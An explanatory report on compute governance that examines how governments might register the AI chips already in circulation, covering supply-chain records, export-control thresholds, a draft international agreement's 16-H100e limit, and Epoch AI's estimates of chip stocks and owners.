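# Registering the AI chips already in circulation

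## Why there is no list of the AI chips already sold

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running artificial intelligence models in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Companies have sold or installed millions of these chips, and no government or international body kept a central list of them. A register would be an official record of each chip's identity, owner and location. Most proposals for one concern chips that factories have yet to make. Registering the existing stock, meaning all AI chips sold or installed before a register begins, is harder because somebody has to find the chips first.

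### Chips, clusters and why governments count them

AI chips are expensive industrial equipment. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk priced an Nvidia A100 or H100 at $10,000 to $40,000. It distinguished these chips from the weaker processors in cars and appliances, and from gaming chips, which can be about as powerful but exchange data with one another more slowly. That speed matters because developers train large models on clusters, in which thousands of AI chips are connected to work on one task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training and only a few to run afterwards.

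Because chips differ in power, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), which measure computing power as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. One threshold in those rules is 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100s, or roughly 16,000 TPP each. A warehouse may hold many old chips but few H100-equivalents, so an inventory needs both the chip count and the H100e total.

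Governments care who holds the chips because the other inputs to AI are hard to control. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, and nobody has a good way to measure talent, but a chip can only be in one place. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make chips a practical target for policy. Large clusters can be detected by their buildings and power supply. Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it. A chip's performance is a number that inspectors can check. And a handful of firms dominate the key steps of production.

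The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on the export, reexport and transfer of commercial goods with possible military use. The controls can apply to a chip already installed abroad if the use of its computing capacity changes, under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains.

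### One chip's route from designer to user

When an H100 leaves the factory, its identity is on record, and the record belongs to private companies. Nvidia designs the chip and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it in a plant known as a foundry. Both have records of the order. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counted fewer than two dozen facilities in the world able to make chips with fine enough circuitry, and thought monitors could reliably determine total output by watching their production lines. The foundry or other firms then cut and package the finished wafers. Shavit notes that the facilities for this are less concentrated than the foundries, and wants secure, verifiable transport between steps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out extra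 checks for foundries and for packaging and test firms. The manufacturer also gives each chip a unique number that, according to the Asterisk essay, is relatively hard to remove.

After that, the records are divided among companies and governments. Designers often do not sell to the final user, Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center in Washington, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. The buyer and seller in each sale have an invoice. If the server crosses a border, the exporter may also have to file a declaration with a government or obtain a license from one. But the chip was made in Asia and may stay there, so it may never pass through a US port where US officials could inspect it.

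The buyer installs the server in a data center and records it as an asset in its own books. Some buyers own the building, while others rent space from a colocation operator, which supplies power, cooling and security for other people's machines. In the last handover, the owner rents the chip's computing time to a cloud tenant, perhaps in another country, while the hardware stays where it is. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they must know how much computing each customer buys, but the colocation operator may know almost nothing about those customers. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry admitted that it had no details from data center operators about their clients in China. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* found this understandable because nobody had required operators to disclose such information before,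 and confidentiality agreements bound most of them.

Some chips skip most of this route. Convergence Analysis, a research group that assessed a possible US chip register before the 2024 election, noted that most designers other than Nvidia and AMD sold cloud access to their in-house chips rather than the chips themselves. The company that designed those chips may be the only one with any sales record of them.

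### Why these records do not make a register

A government would struggle to combine the existing records into a list, partly because they use different units. A designer tracks serial numbers, a distributor's invoice may count servers, a customs form gives a category of goods and a value, and an electricity bill gives power. Without the serial number at every step, nobody can tell whether two entries refer to the same chip.

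The records also don't show the current owner, location or condition of the chips, as a register must. An invoice can prove that a company bought 1,000 chips in 2023, but the company may since have resold some, moved others to a second site and scrapped the ones that failed. The registry in the Asterisk essay would require an update at every change of owner and would also track damaged and retired chips. Most existing chips changed hands without any such requirement. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for the US requiring two foreign organizations to report their dealings with each other to it.

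The most serious problem is that the gaps are systematic. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may lack the formal records on which supply-chain tracing and financial intelligence depend. Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, though Feldgoise stresses how uncertain such figures are, since investigators know only about the diversion they detect. By comparison, Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers a little over 100,000 data center chips, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Customers use it to prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records are used in BIS audits. Nvidia is now making the tool compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. That will enlarge the record considerably, but it will still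 cover only Nvidia chips held by customers who have reason to cooperate.

A register that starts at the factory would avoid many of these difficulties for new chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes one: each chip enters a central database at the point of manufacture, and every later transfer, owner and declared use goes into the same file. With full coverage from the first day, missing chips would show up by subtraction:

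*chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips registered to an owner − chips retired*

The sum can't be done for chips made before the register opened. Analysts can estimate how many were produced, but the estimates don't identify owners, and nobody recorded which chips were retired. Even a perfect factory register opened in January 2026 would contain none of the 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate.

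Barnett argues that enough untracked chips for one large training run may undermine a system of restraint, however small their share of the world total. Old chips do matter somewhat less every year, because each new generation is faster and production keeps growing. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes how they could regain value. New methods let developers train one model on a mixture of hardware, so an evader could add old, unregistered chips to new, registered ones and push a training run over a legal threshold without the regulator's knowledge.

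### Three uses for an inventory

The people who ask for an inventory of AI chips want it for different jobs, and the jobs call for different inventories.

Export enforcement is the most immediate purpose for a list. Enforcers need to know whether a chip has been diverted, meaning that it has gone to a place, user or use that its export terms forbid. Even a patchy list helps, because every chip that turns up in the wrong place is a lead. Feldgoise describes the goal of enforcement as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings, and considers complete prevention impossible. A list for enforcement can also leave out many chips. Malaysia's planned disclosure rules, for instance, will cover only chips subject to US export controls.

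For domestic oversight, a government wants to know which organizations on its territory can train or run the most capable models. Where each chip is located matters less than who controls the large clusters, including those who rent them. The owners are mostly established companies subject to the country's courts. Convergence Analysis regards registration as groundwork for possible later rules, such as limits on the computing power available to certain organizations. The Asterisk essay also proposes that holders of many chips register large training runs in advance, since ownership alone does not show what the chips are being used for.

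A register of chips would be hardest to verify under an agreement between states. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the party trying to cheat is a well-resourced government. Their approach is to locate the chips first, through self-reports and physical inspections or by monitoring the foundries, and then keep them under watch with cameras or secure mechanisms on the chips. They believe inspections could start immediately if states granted access. But inspectors who find every declared chip in its place have confirmed only that the declaration is correct, not that it is complete. Barnett notes that even an honest state would have to convince its rivals that it is hiding no significant computing power, and it may be unwilling to open the military data centers where they would look first.

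So a list that serves BIS well could be nearly useless to a treaty inspector. It would include few of the chips that never left the United States, and those are among the first a Chinese negotiator would ask about.

### How the proposal developed, 2023 to 2026

Shavit's March 2023 paper contains an early detailed design for a "chip owner directory", part of a scheme to let governments verify rules on the training of large models. The directory would record each chip's transfer from foundry to packager to final owner, and the last holder would be responsible for any missing chip. Inspectors would then test the directory by random sampling. Shavit acknowledged that the scheme's weak point is the need for confidence that no secret stockpiles exist. He also observed that the sooner such measures began, the more chips they would cover.

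In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 sought similar information by requiring anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues had included an international chip registry among their policy options in February 2024, but they wrote of tracking the flow and stock of *new* chips, a limitation that many later proposals share. Convergence Analysis then developed a US version with BIS as the registrar and thought the executive branch was likely to take an interest in it soon, but no such register was created.

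Later papers refined the idea. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with a registry run by the United States and its allies, to which producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the chain of custody for chips to nuclear material accountancy, which states and inspectors use to track uranium and plutonium. The comparison works well for new chips, which all come from a few plants, but less well for chips that left those plants years ago without being recorded.

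Attention in Washington moved from who owns the chips to where they are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to verify the location of their advanced chips but would not create a general register of owners. Under a BIS rule of November 2026, companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a license if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia expects to bring a data center bill before its parliament in 2027. Parts of a register are therefore appearing, but they differ in scope and are kept by different bodies.

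### The case for and against

In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) writes of the chips that the United States counts among its most strategic exports, "We have no idea where they go." She argues for location checks as a defense against smuggling to China. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also supports tracking, but because he wants governments to keep the option of halting dangerous AI development. He argues for acting while most of the world's AI computing power still sits in relatively few large data centers, where it is easy to find. If the hardware spreads widely, that may be impossible to reverse.

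Sastry and colleagues ask how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse a chip register, and whose privacy it would invade. They suggest limiting it to certain chips or to large volumes, and note that US businesses already have to report cash receipts above $10,000. Because the chips are so expensive, few private individuals would appear in it. Their warning about espionage is harder to answer. It concerns the reporting of sensitive information about computing power, but it applies directly to a register too. A leaked register would show rivals and thieves where a country keeps its most valuable machines, and the leak would do more damage if the register were better.

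Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to the reach of American law if Washington demanded reports on transfers between foreign companies. It also described BIS as too short of money to run the system without help from Congress. The US chip industry's trade association called the tracking mandates in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to questions about this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review.

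A more basic doubt is whether counting chips will remain worthwhile. Barnett collects estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years at the low rate and about three at the high rate. At the low rate, a register of large clusters would stay useful for some years, and whoever runs it could lower the size threshold over time. But clusters too small to be worth registering would soon be enough for the same job if the high rate is right.

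## Deciding which chips and clusters must be registered

A law creating a register must specify which processors count as AI chips and how many of them one owner may hold without registering. These two choices depend on each other. A broad definition does little harm if only large holders have to register, because someone with a single gaming card is far below the limit. If the limit is low, the same definition could require many owners who have nothing to do with AI to register.

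### Measuring one chip

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use the same measure. Their paper contains a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. It gives this formula:

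*TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length*

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is most of the computation in a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. MacTOPS must be "non-sparse", so it excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

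An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates:

*2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824*

The chip works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP stays about the same. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) uses a TPP of 15,832, a difference too small to matter.

TPP doesn't measure memory or the speed of the links between chips, although both affect training. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think operations per second matter more. One BIS rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), adds a test for memory bandwidth. It allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. More powerful chips face a presumption of denial. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as a chip that qualifies, has a TPP of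 20,919, less than half a percent under the limit.

In October 2023, BIS added a limit on performance density, roughly a chip's performance for its size. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the aim was to stop buyers from matching the performance of restricted chips with a larger number of smaller ones.

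Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by testing the total computing power of a group of chips. They see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they count any chip that its owner could configure to train or run AI. That seems the better method for the existing stock, which includes chips such as Nvidia's H800 and H20, designed for China to stay within the US limits of the time. A legal category may exclude such a chip even though a thousand of them make a large cluster.

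### The thresholds in one unit

The draft agreement sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which might later fall to 8. The US rule of November 2026 sets its limit at 12 million TPP. Two older US figures come from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS has since rescinded. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) let one recipient take 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, and exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, according to JD Supra.

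The last column below shows how long a holding exactly at each limit would take to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, using 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed. The draft agreement would prohibit any larger run.

| Limit | TPP | H100e | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, possible lower limit | 126,592 | 8 | 4 years |
| Draft agreement | 253,184 | 16 | 2 years |
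| US notification rule, 2025 (rescinded) | 3.2 million | 202 | 58 days |
| US data center rule, November 2026 | 12 million | 758 | 15 days |
| US yearly allowance, 2025 (rescinded) | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 7 days |

Only the draft agreement's figures limit what an owner may hold unregistered. The two 2025 figures applied to shipments. The 2026 figure applies to the computing power that a foreign data center provides to companies from Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center could own 100,000 H100s and stay under the 2026 figure if it served no one from those places.

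Reaching a given TPP also takes fewer chips with each generation. According to National Law Review, 758 H100s are enough to exceed 12 million TPP, as are 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Under the draft agreement, seven B200s come to 252,000 TPP, just within the limit, and an eighth would exceed it. The draft separately limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the total on 16 H100s. An owner whose chips carry more memory may reach that limit first.

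### Why 16 chips

Scher and colleagues tie the figure of 16 to the training runs they want to control. Their agreement would prohibit new runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. They then assume 16 H100s training in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, which they call "realistic but optimistic":

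*16 × 1,978 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second*

*10²² operations: about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days*

*10²⁴ operations: about 63.2 million seconds, or 2 years*

Someone with an unregistered group of chips this size could therefore pass the lower threshold in a week. The drafters accept this because models of that scale have so far seemed harmless to them. Reaching the prohibited level would take two years, which they consider somewhat impractical, and a training run as large as DeepSeek-R1's would take eight years.

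Scher and colleagues also took into account that very few individuals have 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find. The researchers describe all their numbers as best guesses.

However, this threshold would miss some prohibited training. The agreement would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to train existing models further, because anyone can download and modify the many powerful models already released. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in 73 days, so an owner could break this rule without having enough chips to have to register. Running a finished model takes even fewer chips, so a government could not tell from the register who can use the strongest models.

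### What a lower or higher limit costs

For every million H100e in the world, fewer than 62,500 holdings can exceed 16 H100e, and only about 1,300 can exceed 758. The real numbers must be far smaller, because most computing power sits in large data centers. But nearly all the owners added by a lower registration limit are small, and each needs an explanation of the rules, a form and perhaps an inspection.

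At 2025 prices, 758 H100s cost about $24 million, so a limit of 758 chips would apply mainly to cloud companies, large AI developers and governments. With a limit of 16, a university laboratory or a start-up might also have to register. An owner could have two H100 servers with eight chips each without registering, but would have to register after adding a third in the same building. With a limit of 8, the owner would have to register after adding the second.

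The higher limit exempts much more computing power. An owner could leave 750 H100s unregistered and complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two weeks, or one the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about two months. Export enforcers would also lose track of small resellers, who may handle diverted chips.

Scher and colleagues also consider lowering the limit in stages. Sites above 100,000 H100e would come under monitoring in the first ten days, those above 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. They admit that this would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

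### Gaming cards and chips that companies keep for themselves

Gaming cards are a problem for any definition based on a chip's intended use. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) explains that US rules make certain less powerful chips easier to export if they are not intended for data centers. But a gaming card can do the same calculations in a data center as in a home computer, and a few hundred of them in racks make a usable cluster, though with slow links between cards.

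It would take 49 cards, each with a third of an H100's TPP, to exceed the draft agreement's limit, so people who play games at home would not have to register. A rendering studio or a former cryptocurrency mine could well exceed it. Applying the limit to combined TPP exempts home gamers without a list of exempt card models, but it also requires paperwork from some businesses that have never trained an AI model. A registrar could reduce that burden by asking them to file once, then again only when they sell cards.

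Google and Amazon have mostly kept the AI chips they design and rented out time on them, so a definition that depends on a sale or an export would miss those chips. The November 2026 rule, for instance, covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so by its terms it does not cover computing power rented from a data center in the United States. A register would have to cover possession, as the draft agreement does. The agreement's examples of clusters above the limit include a pod of 32 Google TPU v6e chips.

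The registrar would still need a TPP for each of these chips. The figure normally comes from the manufacturer's performance claims, and a company that doesn't sell a chip has less reason to publish them. Under BIS's January 2026 rule, exporters who want case-by-case review must state a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, link speed and peak power consumption, and an independent laboratory in the United States confirms the figures on a sample. A registrar could require the same of Google and Amazon, once for each type of chip.

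### Broken chips and divided holdings

Under the draft agreement, a broken, surplus or retired chip counts as a working one until the authorities certify its destruction. This rule inflates the total and makes owners keep dead chips on their lists, but without it an owner could report good chips as scrap and move them elsewhere. Companies have already thrown out failed chips without a certificate, so a registrar would have to decide whether to accept a recycler's receipt, or the owner's word, for those.

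An owner can also stay under a limit by dividing a holding. The draft agreement counts chips together in any of these cases:

- they are in the same place
- the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, which is faster than internet connections outside data centers
- they work on a job together through a network

The US rule has a similar provision for "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that these are separate sites whose physical or digital connections let them operate as a single pool.

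Both tests depend largely on whether chips are connected, which leaves room for evasion. An owner with 50 unconnected sites of 15 H100s each has 750 chips and no cluster above the draft agreement's limit. The draft forbids owners to break up a cluster to escape registration, but the authorities could enforce that only if they knew the cluster had existed. A simpler remedy would be to count each owner's chips across all sites, connected or not, and to treat subsidiaries as part of their parent company. Under the US rule, exporters are already expected to obtain evidence that a foreign data center has checked who owns or controls its customers. BIS's reason, quoted in National Law Review, is to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

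Scher and colleagues worry less about chips that belong to no cluster. They want governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100e, but don't require them to register every sale. They expect few of these chips to remain unaccounted for once the clusters are registered. That may be too optimistic in countries where small resellers have handled many chips.

### How a fixed limit wears down

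The two-year figure assumes that a group of 16 chips works alone. If eight such groups could cooperate without loss, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three months. Real groups would lose time exchanging data over slow links, so an evader would need more than eight to finish that quickly. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes new methods that already let developers train one model on a mixture of hardware.

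Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that sites with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. If an agreement banned such runs, they expected cheating to be covert and perhaps highly distributed, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers. BIS has since addressed a version of this concern in law by applying its 12 million TPP limit across linked sites.

The draft agreement's memory limit is also a defense against distributed training. If each site has to hold a full copy of the model, the site's memory limits the model's size. Scher and Thiergart discuss another defense, restricting a site's outside connections. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and a very slow external one, which could carry a model's answers but not the updates that training requires. Inspectors would need access to the site, so this could only supplement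 a register.

Even if nobody cheats, the limit has to fall over time because better algorithms let the same chips do more. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year, which is the low end of the range that Barnett collected. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100e set in November 2025 should already be down to about 5, and it would drop below a single H100 during 2028. At the high end, a 60-fold gain each year, it would have dropped below a single H100 within months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold efficiency gain by itself, equal to around two years of average progress.

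For this reason, Scher and colleagues include restrictions on AI research in their agreement. Without them, they argue, governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which they consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. A national register would not come with a research ban. If efficiency triples each year, 16 H100s in mid-2030 could do the work of 758 today. A legislature that writes the limit into statute would have to amend it repeatedly, so it would do better to let the registrar lower the limit, as the draft agreement lets its technical body do.

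## Estimating how many chips exist and who owns them

After settling on a definition and a limit, a registrar still needs an estimate of how many chips exist. Without one, the registrar can't tell whether ten million declared chips are nearly all of them or only half. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It divides chip designers' reported revenue by the probable price of their chips.

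### From revenue to chips

The method is easiest to follow for Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for "Compute", the part of its data center business that covers chips and servers but not networking equipment. This revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 and $102.3 billion two years later. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services.

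It then splits the rest among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives give hints on earnings calls. For the quarter ending in April 2025, for example, they said that the new Blackwell chips made up nearly 70 percent of Compute revenue. Finally, it divides each model's revenue by its average price. Prices come from press reports and analysts, so each is a range. A computer repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. The median of the results is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90 percent interval.

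Google publishes no count of its TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing Broadcom's TPU revenue by the price per chip. Broadcom is the supplier that helps design the chips and orders them from TSMC. It earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, and roughly $12 billion of that probably came from Google's TPUs. The price isn't public either, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of silicon, memory and packaging and then allows for Broadcom's profit. At a 60 percent margin, for example, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. This method gives a median price of $12,000 for the v7, the newest TPU in the dataset. One semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean the same revenue paid for 50 percent more chips.

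The evidence for other companies is more mixed. Amazon has disclosed a total for its main chip. The institute combines outside analysts' estimates for Huawei. Cambricon, a Chinese designer, is unusual in publishing exact unit sales in its annual report (117,436 chips in 2025), but its share of the world's computing power is tiny.

### One year of H100 sales, worked through

Nvidia's 2025 fiscal year ran from February 2024 to January 2025. Most of the money came from the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory, which Epoch AI counts together. If software and cloud services made up 3 percent of Compute revenue, hardware brought in:

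*$102.3 billion × 0.97 ≈ $99.2 billion*

About 13 percent of that came from the H20, the weaker chip for China, and about $11 billion from the first Blackwells. That leaves:

*$99.2 billion − $12.9 billion − $11 billion = $75.3 billion*

The institute's central price for 2024 is $28,200, so:

*$75.3 billion ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.67 million chips*

This simplified version happens to agree with the full model. The quarterly estimates Epoch AI published in January 2026 also add up to 2.67 million for calendar year 2024.

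The average price may have been anywhere from $25,000, which would put the estimate at 3.01 million chips, to $32,000, which would put it at 2.35 million. The product mix may also be wrong. If these two models brought in 71 or 81 percent of hardware revenue rather than 76 percent, the estimate at the central price would be 2.49 million or 2.85 million. If both errors push the estimate in the same direction, it could be as low as 2.2 million or as high as 3.2 million for a single year's sales.

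The two inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes at the same time, so the intervals in the dataset are somewhat narrower. The estimate for the third quarter of 2024 is 791,000 chips, with an interval from 676,000 to 930,000.

Company statements occasionally provide a check on the model's estimates. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells outside China. He was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each Blackwell separately, so his second figure meant 3 million whole chips. The model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, which put its Blackwell figure about 15 percent low. A register would need a rule for how to count such chips, or two honest owners could report identical servers differently.

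Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that a coding bug applied higher Nvidia prices than intended for 2024 and 2025, which made the chip count too low.

The largest error was in the estimate for Amazon. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips and said it was "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million. On February 5, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. Epoch had based its estimate mainly on its own figures for two large data center sites and on analysts' views of what share of Amazon's chips those sites held. It has since adopted Amazon's figure.

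### From chips to computing power

The institute converts chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each model's theoretical peak rate of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100e and an H20 as 0.15.

This step makes the product mix matter more. The table shows what $5 billion of Nvidia's revenue represents, depending on which chip customers bought.

| Chip | Price | Chips for $5 billion | H100e |
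|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $12,200 | 410,000 | 61,000 |
| H100 or H200 | $28,200 | 177,000 | 177,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $37,000 | 135,000 | 341,000 |

An analyst who attributes the money to the wrong chip can therefore overstate the number of chips while understating the computing power. The conversion to H100e is also rough because, as Epoch AI warns, chips differ in memory and software. Epoch AI considers H100e most accurate for training, where raw calculation speed is usually the bottleneck.

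The January 2026 table, using Amazon's own figure for Trainium2, adds up to about 19.6 million physical chips sold since 2022. Nvidia accounts for about 9.5 million of these and Google for 5.7 million. Google and Amazon have kept most of the chips they designed, so together they could probably list around two fifths of the world's AI chips without anyone tracing a sale.

### The size of the stock

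Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e, without giving an upper bound. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates this figure to January 8, 2026. Later figures are higher, partly because the explorer's first edition only had data partway into the last quarter of 2025. The later figures also don't all measure the same thing.

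| Date | H100e | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 (published) | Over 15 million | Chips sold or delivered, last quarter of 2025 incomplete |
| End of 2025 | About 20 million | Chips sold |
| End of 2025 | About 16 million | Chips in operation |
| March 31, 2026 | 20.2 million | World computing capacity |

For the third row, Epoch AI assumed that chips start work one quarter after they are sold. The last row, from Epoch AI's analysis *Largest AI Data Center* (2026), nearly equals the sales total from three months earlier, as expected with the same lag.

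Epoch AI estimated that the stock had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1, doubling about every seven months. It fitted this trend to quarterly sales rather than to the accumulated stock. In October 2026 it found that growth in quarterly sales had slowed to about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly 6 times in 2023.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a similar figure for November 2026, when computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace held throughout 2026, total sales would rise from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 52 million at the end of 2026. This extrapolation could easily be off by several million.

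### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership divides Nvidia's sales among customers much as the sales model divides revenue among chips. Nvidia tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, and analysts estimate how much each of them bought. Epoch then checks whether those purchases fit each company's total capital spending. For 2025, it attributed about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, 13 percent to Meta, 9 percent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 percent to Oracle.

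These estimated shares depend on how Nvidia's statements are interpreted. For much of 2025, the company attributed about half of its data center revenue to "large cloud service providers". The institute assumes that this phrase excludes Meta, which has no cloud business. On that assumption, the five companies together bought about 60 percent, but if Nvidia did include Meta, they bought about half.

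These five companies, often called hyperscalers, have a larger share of the world total when the count includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI computing power in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Its statements that they own "over 70 percent" refer to the later date. The "over 60 percent" in Epoch AI's work on growth is the share of computing power from chips designed by Nvidia, regardless of who owns them.

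Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) names Google as the largest owner, with around 5 million H100 equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those are TPUs (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Nvidia was paid for the smuggled chips, so they are probably still in the world total, but listed under other owners.

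The TPU figure will be harder to assign to owners from now on because some of the new TPUs are not for Google. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive on TPU shipments for Anthropic. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, equal to about half of Google's total TPU holdings at the end of 2025.

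### Owners and users

A list of owners would leave out some of the most important users. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025. The estimates are based on financial filings, studies of the developers' data centers, and the developers' statements about electrical power.

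| Developer | H100e used (median) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five laboratories together used about 6.1 million H100e, well under half of the 16 million in operation. Relative to their medians, the intervals for DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the widest, because the institute is unsure how Google and Meta divide their chips between these laboratories and their other work. Counting the two companies' total holdings more carefully would not reduce that uncertainty.

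Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the institute assigns ownership informally, without strict legal or financial criteria. Its dataset may credit a data center entirely to one technology company even when outside investors or the building's developer own part of it, as with some xAI (now SpaceXAI) sites. This approach is sensible for studying who controls computing power, but a register has to name the party legally responsible for each chip.

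### What the totals leave out

Epoch AI does not subtract failed or retired chips from its cumulative sales figures, because it considers the loss negligible given how fast the total is growing. That is reasonable for estimating computing power but wrong for a register. Epoch AI assumes that a chip typically lasts three to six years, and it estimates that Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s in 2022. If those chips lasted only three years, they would all have been gone by the end of 2025. The world total would then have been only about 220,000 H100e too high, or roughly 1 percent, but the registrar would be looking for 700,000 chips that no longer worked, with no way to tell a scrapped chip from a hidden one.

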